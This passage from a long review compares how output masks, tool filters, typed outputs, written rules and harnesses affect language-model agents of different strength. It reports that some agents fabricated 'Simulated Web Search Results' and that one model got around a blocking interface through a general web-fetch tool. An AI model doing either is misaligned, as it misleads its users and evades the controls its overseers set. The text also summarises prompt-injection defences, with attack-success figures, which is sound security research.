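A mask designed for an agent's final answer can prevent the agent from calling a tool when that is the right next step. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a commercial system that analyses inquiries from foreign buyers. In their main test, a lighting importer asked for a quote on 2,000 reels of LED strip, and the agent had to look up the company and the relevant product standards. Six open models, with between 20 and 397 billion parameters, called a tool every time when they could answer in any form, but never when the harness also required a JSON answer.

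Li and colleagues found the cause in the software that ran the Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to start with a brace, so the mask gave the tag a probability of zero. The format therefore excluded the correct next step, which violated the proof's first assumption.

Explicit instructions to use the tools and an API setting that was supposed to require a tool call made no difference. Training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the mask overrides whatever preference the model has learned. Some models wrote in a field that a search was needed but could not run one. Another wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in the field for the buyer's background. A harness that checked only the format would have accepted these answers.

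The solution was to let the model use its tools without a mask, then call it again with the results and enforce JSON only for the final answer. This raised tool use from 0% to 100% and kept every answer in the right format, but it required an extra model call.

The main comparison used one task and five runs per condition, although more than 200 further queries on one of the Qwen models gave the same result. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the study, kept calling tools throughout, possibly because its provider enforces JSON differently. The 397-billion-parameter model failed as completely as the 20-billion-parameter one. The failures are more likely to come from the software that runs the open models, but a benchmark that compared these models with GPT-5.4-mini would seem to show that the constraint harms weaker models.

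### Typed outputs as a defence

Typed outputs also force a format, in this case for security, so that a quarantined model can pass on a value but not an instruction. Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended version.

| Agent and model | What the quarantined model returns | Tasks completed, without → with defence | Attack success, without → with defence |
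|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug and the relevant files and lines | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The two GPT-4o agents lost no performance, while the agent using the stronger GPT-5.2 kept only 66% of its performance. This looks like the reported pattern, but each task used only one model, and the tasks differ greatly in how much information the types can carry. A time slot contains nearly everything the scheduling agent needs from an e-mail. The shopping agent may have needed even less from customer reviews, because the benchmark originally had none and Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o. Its task was to find a product matching the user's description,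 and much of the information it needed was on the product page, which the defence left readable.

A bug report is much harder to compress. It might explain that a function should return an empty list when a file is missing, but currently crashes. The quarantined model can pass on the file, the line numbers and the category "uncaught exception", but not what the function should return. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to this missing context. The defended agent also had extra stages, including one that wrote three repair plans and another that chose among them, so some of the loss may have come from the added work. Testing whether stronger models lose more would require running models of different strengths on the same task.

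Typed outputs don't suit tasks such as "do what the plumber's e-mail asks", in which the acting model needs to understand text that nobody could list in advance. A developer also has to design the types for each task, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a workable set for bug reports.

The types provide security only if the permitted values are safe to act on. If the quarantined model could supply the recipient's account number, which is an integer, a thief could redirect a payment without passing on any instruction. Limiting the model to the owner's saved payees would prevent that.

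The quarantined model can still reason at length in ordinary language, as long as the harness discards the reasoning and passes on only the typed value. A forced function call that leaves no room for reasoning, like the one that lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 60% to 10%, would reduce accuracy without making the agent safer.

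## Does a shorter list of tools or permitted actions help?

A shorter list helps when it leaves out only options that would never have worked. It often hurts when a model has to predict which tools a task will need, because a wrong prediction removes a tool the agent needs. Weaker models seem to benefit more from a well-chosen short list, but they are worse at choosing one.

### Code that rejects illegal moves

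The clearest gain comes from games. In a chess competition run by the data-science site Kaggle, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own protection against illegal moves.

For each game, Flash writes two Python functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. A test program then plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps and stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. Flash sees up to five of these failures, with their error messages, and rewrites the code. It revises both functions if the checker had approved the illegal move, but only the proposer if the checker had rejected it. The search keeps many versions of the code and favours improving those with a high share of legal moves, but sometimes tries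 less explored ones. The search took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for chess. In new test runs of all 145 games, the finished code made no illegal moves.

During play, Flash picks a move and the checker examines it before it reaches the game. If the move is illegal, Flash gets a warning and tries again. With the checker, Flash came out ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, winning 56.3% of all matches to Pro's 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, Flash with the checker had an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without it.

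Lou and colleagues give no result for Pro with the filter, so their experiment shows that a filter can lift a weaker model above an unfiltered stronger one, but not that the stronger model would gain less. Pro might gain just as much if it also loses games to illegal moves. If it rarely makes them, the filter would help little but do no harm, because it blocks only moves that the game would have rejected anyway, as did the masks that Huang and Ontañón used in their strategy game. The warning and the second try may also account for part of the weaker model's gain.

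Lou and colleagues then had Flash write code that plays the one-player games by itself, so the model no longer chose any moves. This time the search rewarded high scores as well as legal moves. The code averaged 0.870, ahead of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting (0.844), and cost almost nothing to run. This works because a game's rules never change and a program can test the code thousands of times. Neither is true of an e-mail assistant's work.

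### Choosing tools before reading any data

In AgentDojo's tool filter, a model selects the tools relevant to the task before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the harness removes the other tools until the task ends. The table shows how this affected three sets of AgentDojo runs.

| Runs | Benign utility, without → with filter | Attack success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 67.1% → 69.7% | 45.7% → 6.5% |
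| Average of eight open models, 2026 | 47.2% → 32.7% | 16.9% → 3.0% |
| *NOMOS*, Banking tasks only, 2026 | 79.2% → 58.3% | 46.5% → 11.8% |

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports the GPT-4o figures from runs that AgentDojo's developers published. The two utility scores match 51 and 53 solved tasks out of 76, so the apparent gain of two tasks could easily be chance. In the same set of runs, repeating the user's request after every tool call raised benign utility to 82.9% without removing any tools. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested in 2024 that several of their defences raised benign utility by putting more emphasis on the original instructions, a benefit that a developer can get from a reminder alone.

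The eight open models among the 15 that Xu and colleagues tested have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The filter cut their token use from 32,500 to 11,100 per run, which matters when running a small model on a laptop or phone, though some of the reduction may have come from agents giving up early because they lacked a tool. But the models kept only 69% of their benign utility. Under attack, utility fell less, from 37.4% to 31.2%, because the filter prevented many attacks from derailing the task. Xu and colleagues give only averages for the filter, so it's unclear whether the weakest of the eight lost the most.

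*NOMOS* (2026), which introduces a defence that checks each tool call separately, found an even larger loss in points. Ten more of the 48 attack-free runs failed with the filter than without it. *NOMOS* attributes this to the filter deciding once for the whole task and removing tools that turned out to be needed. With its own defence, the loss on the same tasks was 8.3 points.

### How a bad choice reverses the effect

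To pay the plumber's bill, the agent needs read_email to find the amount and send_money to make the payment. A model that focuses on the word "pay" might keep only send_money. The agent then can't complete the task, however well it would have used both tools.

Suppose an agent completes a share u of its tasks with the full list of tools and a share v with a short list that contains every tool it needs. If the model that shortens the list keeps every necessary tool with probability c, and a missing tool always makes the task fail, the agent completes a share c × v of its tasks. Shortening the list therefore helps only if c is greater than u / v.

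A hypothetical weak agent might complete 35% of tasks with the full list and 45% with the right short list, so it gains whenever c is above 78%. A hypothetical strong agent that improves from 90% to just 92% gains only if c is above 98%. Suppose each task requires three tools and the filter keeps each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then keeps all three in 0.95³ = 86% of tasks, so c is 86%. The weak agent's score rises to 39%, and the strong agent's falls to 79%. This matches the reported pattern, and it occurs here because the filter is equally reliable for both agents.

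In most of these experiments, however, the agent's own model does the filtering. If the weak model keeps each necessary tool only 85% of the time, it keeps all three in 61% of tasks, and its score drops to 28%, lower than before filtering. The eight open models' average loss fits this explanation. They must have lost a necessary tool in about 31% of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, or in more if the shorter list helped them in other ways.

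### Tasks whose tools nobody can foresee

A better model can choose tools well only if the request contains enough information. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such a change, set in online shopping, software repositories and daily errands. For example, an agent buying a product may reach a checkout page that tells it to log in, and then need a one-time code from the owner's inbox. The request doesn't mention e-mail, so the filter has probably withdrawn the tool for reading it.

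| Model | Benign utility without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% |
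| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7% | 0% |

The filter made nearly all the tasks impossible, so every model ended up near zero and those that started highest fell furthest. Llama kept half of its score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept none, but Llama's half was only three tasks out of 60, so the difference isn't strong evidence that restrictions hurt capable models more. The filter didn't help any of the weaker models.

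The results do show that greater ability offers no protection when the request leaves out what the agent will need. The filter's prompt may have made this worse. It limits the selection to relevant tools, so a model that follows it closely will discard any tool it might have kept as a precaution. Telling the model to keep a few spare read-only tools might have preserved more utility, at some risk to security.

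### Retrieving parts or designing them

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, found both halves of the reported pattern in one experiment, although the restriction was unrelated to safety. Their agents build three-dimensional objects, such as a wheelchair, from a name and a picture. An agent can retrieve ready-made parts from a pool with at least three times as many parts as the object needs, or it can design parts itself. Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 25 objects with both options available, with retrieval only, and with design only.

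The open model Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 61.7 out of 100 for structural soundness and design when it could only retrieve parts, and 34.1 when it had to create them all. Both conditions restrict the model, so to judge whether restriction helped, we need its score with both options. On the benchmark's main set of 200 objects, where it could retrieve or create parts, it averaged about 39 on the same measures. The two sets of objects differ, but the retrieval-only score is more than 20 points higher, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' observation that merely adding the option to create parts can lower a weaker model's score.

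By contrast, when frontier models could either create or retrieve parts, they chose to create them more often. They did as well or better when they could only create them. Limiting them to retrieval could hold them back, because the pool might not contain a part with the right shape.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker models' losses to the larger number of decisions that creating a part involves. Their error logs also suggest a simpler cause: many failed attempts to create a part broke the design tool's conventions, for example by listing the corners of a shape clockwise. Open models succeeded in 51.7% of their attempts, compared with 95.7% for closed models. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 89.4%, so an open model of moderate size can learn these conventions. If the tool corrected such mistakes automatically, removing the option to create parts might help weaker models much less.

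Per 100 tool calls, open models also referred 7.2 times to parts they had never placed, compared with 0.3 times for closed models. Often they were trying to attach a part they had already failed to create. One faulty call could therefore spoil several later steps, as in the earlier example of small errors compounding over a long task.

### How many tools are too many?

Developers also shorten tool lists because long ones are hard for models to use. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang et al., 2025) measured the effect of list length on 12 models, using 250 tasks and 552 real tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to software. Each model worked with a minimal set of tools that human annotators had chosen for the task, and then with a list of more than 220. A few could also handle the full list. The table leaves out three models that had to call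 tools differently when the list was long, and a dash marks an untested list.

| Model | Minimal set | More than 220 tools | More than 550 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7% | 18.9% | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.1% | 37.7% | – |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.4% | 49.9% | – |
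| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |

The weakest model scored almost 50% higher with the minimal set than with 220 tools, while the strongest in the table did equally well with either. Among the models in between, ability didn't reliably predict which would do better with more tools. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored higher than Qwen3-235B-2507 with the minimal set, but they got worse with the longer list while it gained 8 points. The older Qwen3-235B, which has the same number of parameters as the 2507 version, lost 4 points. Lei and colleagues credit the newer model's recent training for agent work, which fits the earlier finding in *TimeART* that a model has to learn what its tools can do before more of them help. With 250 tasks, differences of three or four points could be chance.

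GPT-5's unusual drop, from 68.1% with the minimal set to 23.4% with the longer one, probably reflects the calling method more than the number of tools. Its provider accepted at most 128 tools, so for the longer list Lei and colleagues had to put the descriptions in the prompt and have the model write its calls as text. When they made Claude 4 Sonnet do the same with the longer list, its score fell from 62.4% to 15.1%. GPT-5's result should therefore not count as evidence that a short list especially helps strong models.

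One of Claude's successes shows why extra tools can help. With the minimal set of tools, it gave one an authorisation value of the wrong type, received an error and gave up. With the longer list, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching web content and finished the task. Lei and colleagues call this "hacking" behaviour, because the model got around the interface that had blocked it. When a developer removes tools for security, such workarounds are part of what the restriction has to prevent, so some of a strong model's lost performance may be the restriction working as intended.

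The minimal set is also better than anything a developer could normally provide, since the annotators already knew how to solve each task. Lei and colleagues tried a more realistic version in which the model described the tools it needed and a search returned the five best-matching groups. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 39.8% this way, below both its 56.6% with the annotators' choice and its 52.1% with the whole list of 220. Qwen3-235B-2507 fell to 39.4%.

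### Later tests with small models

Studies from 2026 confirm that long lists hurt small models, though none repeats Lei and colleagues' comparison across a wide range of ability. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added useless tools to a working set of 15. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. A list of 43, fitted to the results of 400 earlier requests, raised it to 59.8%. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 34.5% as the full list grew, but was between 53.8% and 61.2% with fitted lists of about seven tools. The added tools were useless by design, so removing them carried no risk.

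Long lists also make some models more likely to call no tool at all. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the tool descriptions took up more of its input. The harm from long lists varies widely between experiments. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites tests by Kate and colleagues in which performance dropped by 7% to 85% with between 49 and 741 tools.

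Willingness to use tools also does not rise steadily with model size. *Lomekwi* (2026) gave models a set of tools, only one of which could solve the problem, and told them so. The smallest models relied on the tools because they could not do the arithmetic themselves. A 9-billion-parameter model ignored the tools completely in 80 of 180 attempts, apparently because it overestimated its own ability, and a shorter list won't help a model that ignores its tools. A 27-billion-parameter model tried the tools more than any other, even though it could solve 119 of the 180 problems by hand.

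Training can improve the selection. *TinyAgent* (2024) built assistants for a MacBook from models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained them to call functions, and used a separate method to retrieve only the relevant tools for each request. The assistants matched or exceeded GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, at function calling. The training and the shorter prompts both contributed, so this result doesn't show how much the selection alone helped.

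Another option is to let the agent recover from a bad selection. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-27B with ten tasks. Automatic selection found only 65% of the necessary tools in a catalogue of 200, and 44% in a catalogue of 2,000. Some form of selection was unavoidable with the larger catalogue, because its tool descriptions did not fit in the model's input. When the agent could keep asking for missing tools without limit, it solved eight tasks with the smaller catalogue and four with the larger one. When the harness instead let it write code that could use the whole catalogue, followed by at most two requests for more tools, it solved nine tasks with either catalogue. Ten tasks are too few to establish an exact success rate.

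A security filter can't safely restore a removed tool just because the agent asks for it. Once the agent has read a stranger's e-mail, its request for send_money may come from instructions in that e-mail. CapLite became vulnerable for the same reason when Xu and colleagues let its planner add actions after reading data. The harness could still restore tools that only read the owner's files, or ask the owner before restoring any others.

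## Do written rules stop helping as models improve?

Detailed written rules often help less as models improve, mainly because stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that the rules target. Some of the weakest models also gain little, because they can't follow the rules. There are exceptions among both weak and strong models. Most of the experiments use only one or two models at each level of ability.

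Nearly all of these experiments add structure to make a model more reliable, not to stop an attacker. They are still relevant to safety constraints because they give models of different strength the same instructions and compare the results.

### Asking a model and stopping it

A developer who wants an agent to pay only saved payees can write that rule in the prompt, or write code that refuses every other payment. A model can misread or ignore the written rule, but the code refuses those payments whatever the model does. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such a written rule a "Pretty Please" request and recommends code wherever a rule is precise enough to program.

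Agents often break written rules. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites one evaluation in which coding agents followed individual policies about 80% to 86% of the time. In another, four models never followed rules that required them to reject a contribution to a project, even when the prompt quoted the exact rule.

A written rule can help a stronger model more than a weaker one, because it works only if the model applies it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke company rules in 286 of 300 risky cases when their prompts did not include the rules. Adding the rules cut this to 122, although the agents still lacked some of the facts they needed to apply them. With the rules in their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 25% of its cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

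In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested a similar demand both as code and as a written request. Their harness is for models small enough to run on a laptop. When a model declares a task finished, the code runs checks, such as whether the required files exist, and sends the model back to work if they fail. Switching off five of the six end-of-task interventions lowered the average score of Gemma-4-E2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, from 0.861 to 0.710.

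In a separate test, Wang and Huang used the prompt to tell the model to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Across Mingbird and three other harnesses, the score fell slightly in two, rose slightly in one and stayed the same in the fourth. The gap between Mingbird and the others did not detectably narrow, so for this small model, the written instruction did not replace the check. They did not repeat the comparison on a strong model, which might have followed the instruction.

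### Rules that misled GPT-5

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported that a set of rules helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-5 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The test compared three prompts. The first was the problem alone, and the second added an instruction to think step by step. The third added the rules, which were to work step by step, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, apply no outside common sense, and label the final answer.

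| Model | Problems | Problem alone | Step by step | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with the rules, in a single run. Even if the rules fixed four answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

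The scoring may also have favoured the rules. The software looked first for the label "Final Answer", which only the third prompt required. If it found neither that label nor a similar marker, it took the last number in the reply, which could be the wrong one. Khan reports that this extraction worked more than 99% of the time. The effect was therefore probably small, but GPT-4o's gain was small too.

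Whether the rules "hurt" GPT-5 depends on the comparison. They cancelled the benefit of the step-by-step request, returning the model's score to exactly what it was with the problem alone. Better rules could have added at most one correct answer, because GPT-5 solved 99 of the 100 sample problems with the simpler prompt.

The rules did prevent some mistakes. In one problem, a host invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come, so the answer is 12 bags. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absences twice and answered nine. With the rules, it applied the ratio once and got 12.

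The same ban on common sense made GPT-5 fail a problem about a lemonade stand that sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 answered that it could not determine the result because the phrase might mean the same total takings. This is the *options removed* effect, since the rule barred an inference the model needed. These examples are better as illustrations than as data, because Khan's account of another GPT-5 error gives the answer as 12 but quotes working that leads to 15.

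Some written limits favour the stronger model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined the 7.7% of benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the models were told to be brief, the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. The content of the rules therefore matters as well as their number.

### Six models and three levels of instruction

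*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested the idea that better models need less structure. It compared light, balanced and strict prompts on HEAT-24, a benchmark of 24 small tasks such as fixing a bug, or reading a set of files and reporting a value in JSON. The light prompt gave little more than the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model was allowed to change. The strict prompt had six stages, the same kind of file list, success criteria and instructions for checking the work.

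| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

Structure did not simply help weak models and hinder strong ones. Among the large models, Gemini did best with the light prompt, but Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict one. Among the small models, Gemma was unaffected, while Qwen3.5-2B needed some structure but failed when it got more. Gemini also did worse with the balanced prompt than with the strict one, so even for a single model, more instruction was not always worse.

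Each model attempted each task once per prompt, so one task is worth 4.2 percentage points. Qwen3.5-122B gained only one task between the light and strict prompts, which is not evidence of an effect by itself. Gemini lost seven tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in 40. That is fairly good evidence, though weaker than it looks because the table allows many such comparisons. Qwen3.5-2B went from 0 tasks to 14 and back to 1, which is far too large a change to be chance. Cho suggests that chat models do better with light prompts and reasoning models with strict ones, but Cho drew that distinction after seeing the results and based it on one model of each kind.

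Gemini still completed every file-editing and repair task. All of its failures with the longer prompts were answers in the wrong format. Cho suggests that the multi-stage procedure led it to describe its work when the task called for bare JSON. Masking only the final answer, or reading it more leniently, might have recovered much of the loss.

Qwen3.5-2B's collapse may be partly technical. The small models could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, and every prompt included the contents of all twelve files, so the strict instructions left less room. But Gemma had the same limit and kept its score. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-2B changed a file outside the permitted list in 15 of the 24 tasks, even though the prompt contained that list. Code could have blocked these changes, but the tasks would still have failed.

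### What happens when the rules multiply

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep following rules as the number of rules grows. Most of the benchmark's 784 writing tasks give an outline and attach rules to individual sections, such as writing one in German or using the word "tournament" at least three times. On short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 with the fewest rules to 0.47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

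They then compared sections that had the same number of rules while the number of rules elsewhere in the document increased. Each of the three increases lowered GPT-5 nano's score on such a section by an average of 5.5%, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K3. Of the 14 models tested, the nine stronger ones lost at most 1.7% per increase, and the five smaller ones lost between 2.7% and 5.5%. Adding a safety rule to a small model's prompt may therefore make the model less likely to follow the rules already there.

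The smaller model, GPT-5 nano, matched GPT-5.5 at 0.71 when a few rules applied to the whole document and there was no outline. The scores are probably too high, because the model that judged the content accepted 45 of 78 answers that human annotators had rejected. More importantly, the benchmark measures whether a model obeys rules, not whether the rules improve its work. The results help explain why the weakest models may not benefit from detailed instructions, but they don't show whether strong models need them.

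### Coding harnesses

A coding harness usually combines written procedures with extra tools, so it gives the model new options as well as removing some. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared elaborate harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one in which the model works through the command line. On a public leaderboard for repairing software, the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model had fewer failures left to fix, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gain equals 29% of the weaker model's failures and only 16% of the stronger one's.

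Hu and colleagues then ran ten open models on 300 harder repair tasks, using both mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and OpenCode, a full product. In the Qwen family, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points (18 tasks) for the weakest model to 2.7 (8 tasks) for the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, the weakest model, R1, gained little from OpenCode, the middle models gained more, and the strongest, V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. R1 took only 9 steps per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that it could not make use of the extra tools.

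The trend reversed on two less familiar kinds of task. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and V4-Pro's by 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that recent models depend less on a harness for software repair because developers have trained them on it. A model that is too capable to benefit from a harness on one task can therefore be only just capable enough to benefit from one on another.

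A harness that raises scores overall can also contain parts that lower them. When Hu and colleagues added components to the minimal harness one at a time, specialised helper agents raised the two models' ProgramBench scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Automatically shortening the agent's history lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details the agent needed later.

### Harnesses that strong models build for weaker ones

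In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, then tested it on 3,900 questions about what people believe or want, such as where someone expects to find an object that was moved while they were away. Each strong model was given the answers to 195 other questions and could revise its harness any number of times. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% alone and averaged 76.3% over 57 runs with these harnesses. The best run reached 91.2%.

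Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table compares the two models using these builders' harnesses for each.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash, without → with harness |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |
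| Average | 49% → 75% | 76% → 87% |

Gemini gained less than half as many points as GPT-5.4-mini, but the harnesses removed a similar share of each model's errors (46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini). On BigToM, where both models started near 50%, Gemini, the stronger model, gained slightly more. Much of the weaker model's apparent advantage therefore comes from having had more errors to fix.

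The harnesses did carry more risk for the stronger model. They lowered Gemini's average score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's in none. Most of the losses were on Hi-ToM and MuMA-ToM, where Gemini already got most answers right, so a new procedure could spoil more answers than it could fix.

The harnesses also answered many of the questions with code instead of the model. Runs in which code answered more questions tended to score higher, and one run in which code answered every question scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that result, so the result doesn't show that the structure helped a weak model reason. As with the game-playing code in *AutoHarness* and GPT-5's plans for small computer-use agents, the constrained system improved because something other than the weak model made the decisions.

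### A rise and a fall

These results suggest that structure does little for a model that can't follow it, helps one that can, and becomes useless or harmful once the model would have done well anyway. The noisy-chooser formula can produce this pattern. Suppose the earlier agent, with its ten ways to handle the plumber's bill, has written rules that steer it away from seven of the eight worthless actions. To benefit, it must first pick the right one of three possible readings of the rules, which it does with its usual skill, b. If it picks a wrong reading, it fails. It also fails in the one task in twenty where the rules forbid something the task needs.

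| Skill b | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the simplicity and precision of the rules matter. Simpler rules would help weaker agents more, because more of those agents would interpret the rules correctly. More precise rules would reduce the harm to strong agents. Weak and strong refer to skill at a particular task, so a model that no longer needs a harness for repairing software may still benefit from one when writing a program from scratch.

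No experiment has tested many models on one task across the full range of model strength, and the choice of measure can create or hide a trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) ran five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The difference between the best and worst harness did not shrink as models grew, but the studied harness lost its lead over its best rival at 3.7 billion parameters because the rival had improved. Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.55 with a 2-billion-parameter model to 0.05 with a 35-billion-parameter one, which could also reflect improvement in the rival rather than a smaller benefit from Mingbird.

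Differences between individual models can also outweigh any general trend. On a set of long-context tasks in *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3 started at 9.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 10%, but the best harness for each added 33 points to GLM's score and 15 to Gemini's. In a test of compliance with banking rules in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer and 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. The choice of harness made no detectable difference to one of the DeepSeek models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that the better harness for one model could be the worse one for another.

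Developers therefore have to retest their harnesses when they change models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as the model improves. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its input limit. Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness to correct this, and had to reconsider them when they moved to Claude Opus 4.5. Developers can test a reliability rule like this by removing it and seeing whether ordinary scores fall, but they can't test a security rule this way.

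## Is the pattern different when safety is trained into the model?

In early experiments, safety training hurt small models more than large ones, the reverse of the pattern that Foerster and colleagues reported for fixed plans. Later results suggest that the training data matters more than model size. Badly chosen examples can ruin even a 70-billion-parameter model, and safety training can leave a 4-billion-parameter model almost unharmed if the examples are well chosen.

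### Changing the weights

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes system-level defences, which constrain the system around a model, from model-level defences, which developers train into it. Training adjusts the model's weights using examples of the behaviour developers want. To protect the plumber's payment, a harness might refuse any transfer to an unknown account. Developers could instead train the model on many texts with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them.

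Unlike the harness's code, a trained model can still be fooled. Training against prompt injection could also make the model worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics, because the same weights produce everything it writes, whereas a harness rule affects only the actions it covers. But a trained defence adds no extra steps when the agent runs.

Researchers call the resulting loss an alignment tax or safety tax, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page also includes developers' time and extra computing power in the tax, but most experiments measure only performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score before safety training minus its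 score afterwards, so a negative tax means the score improved.

### The early results by model size

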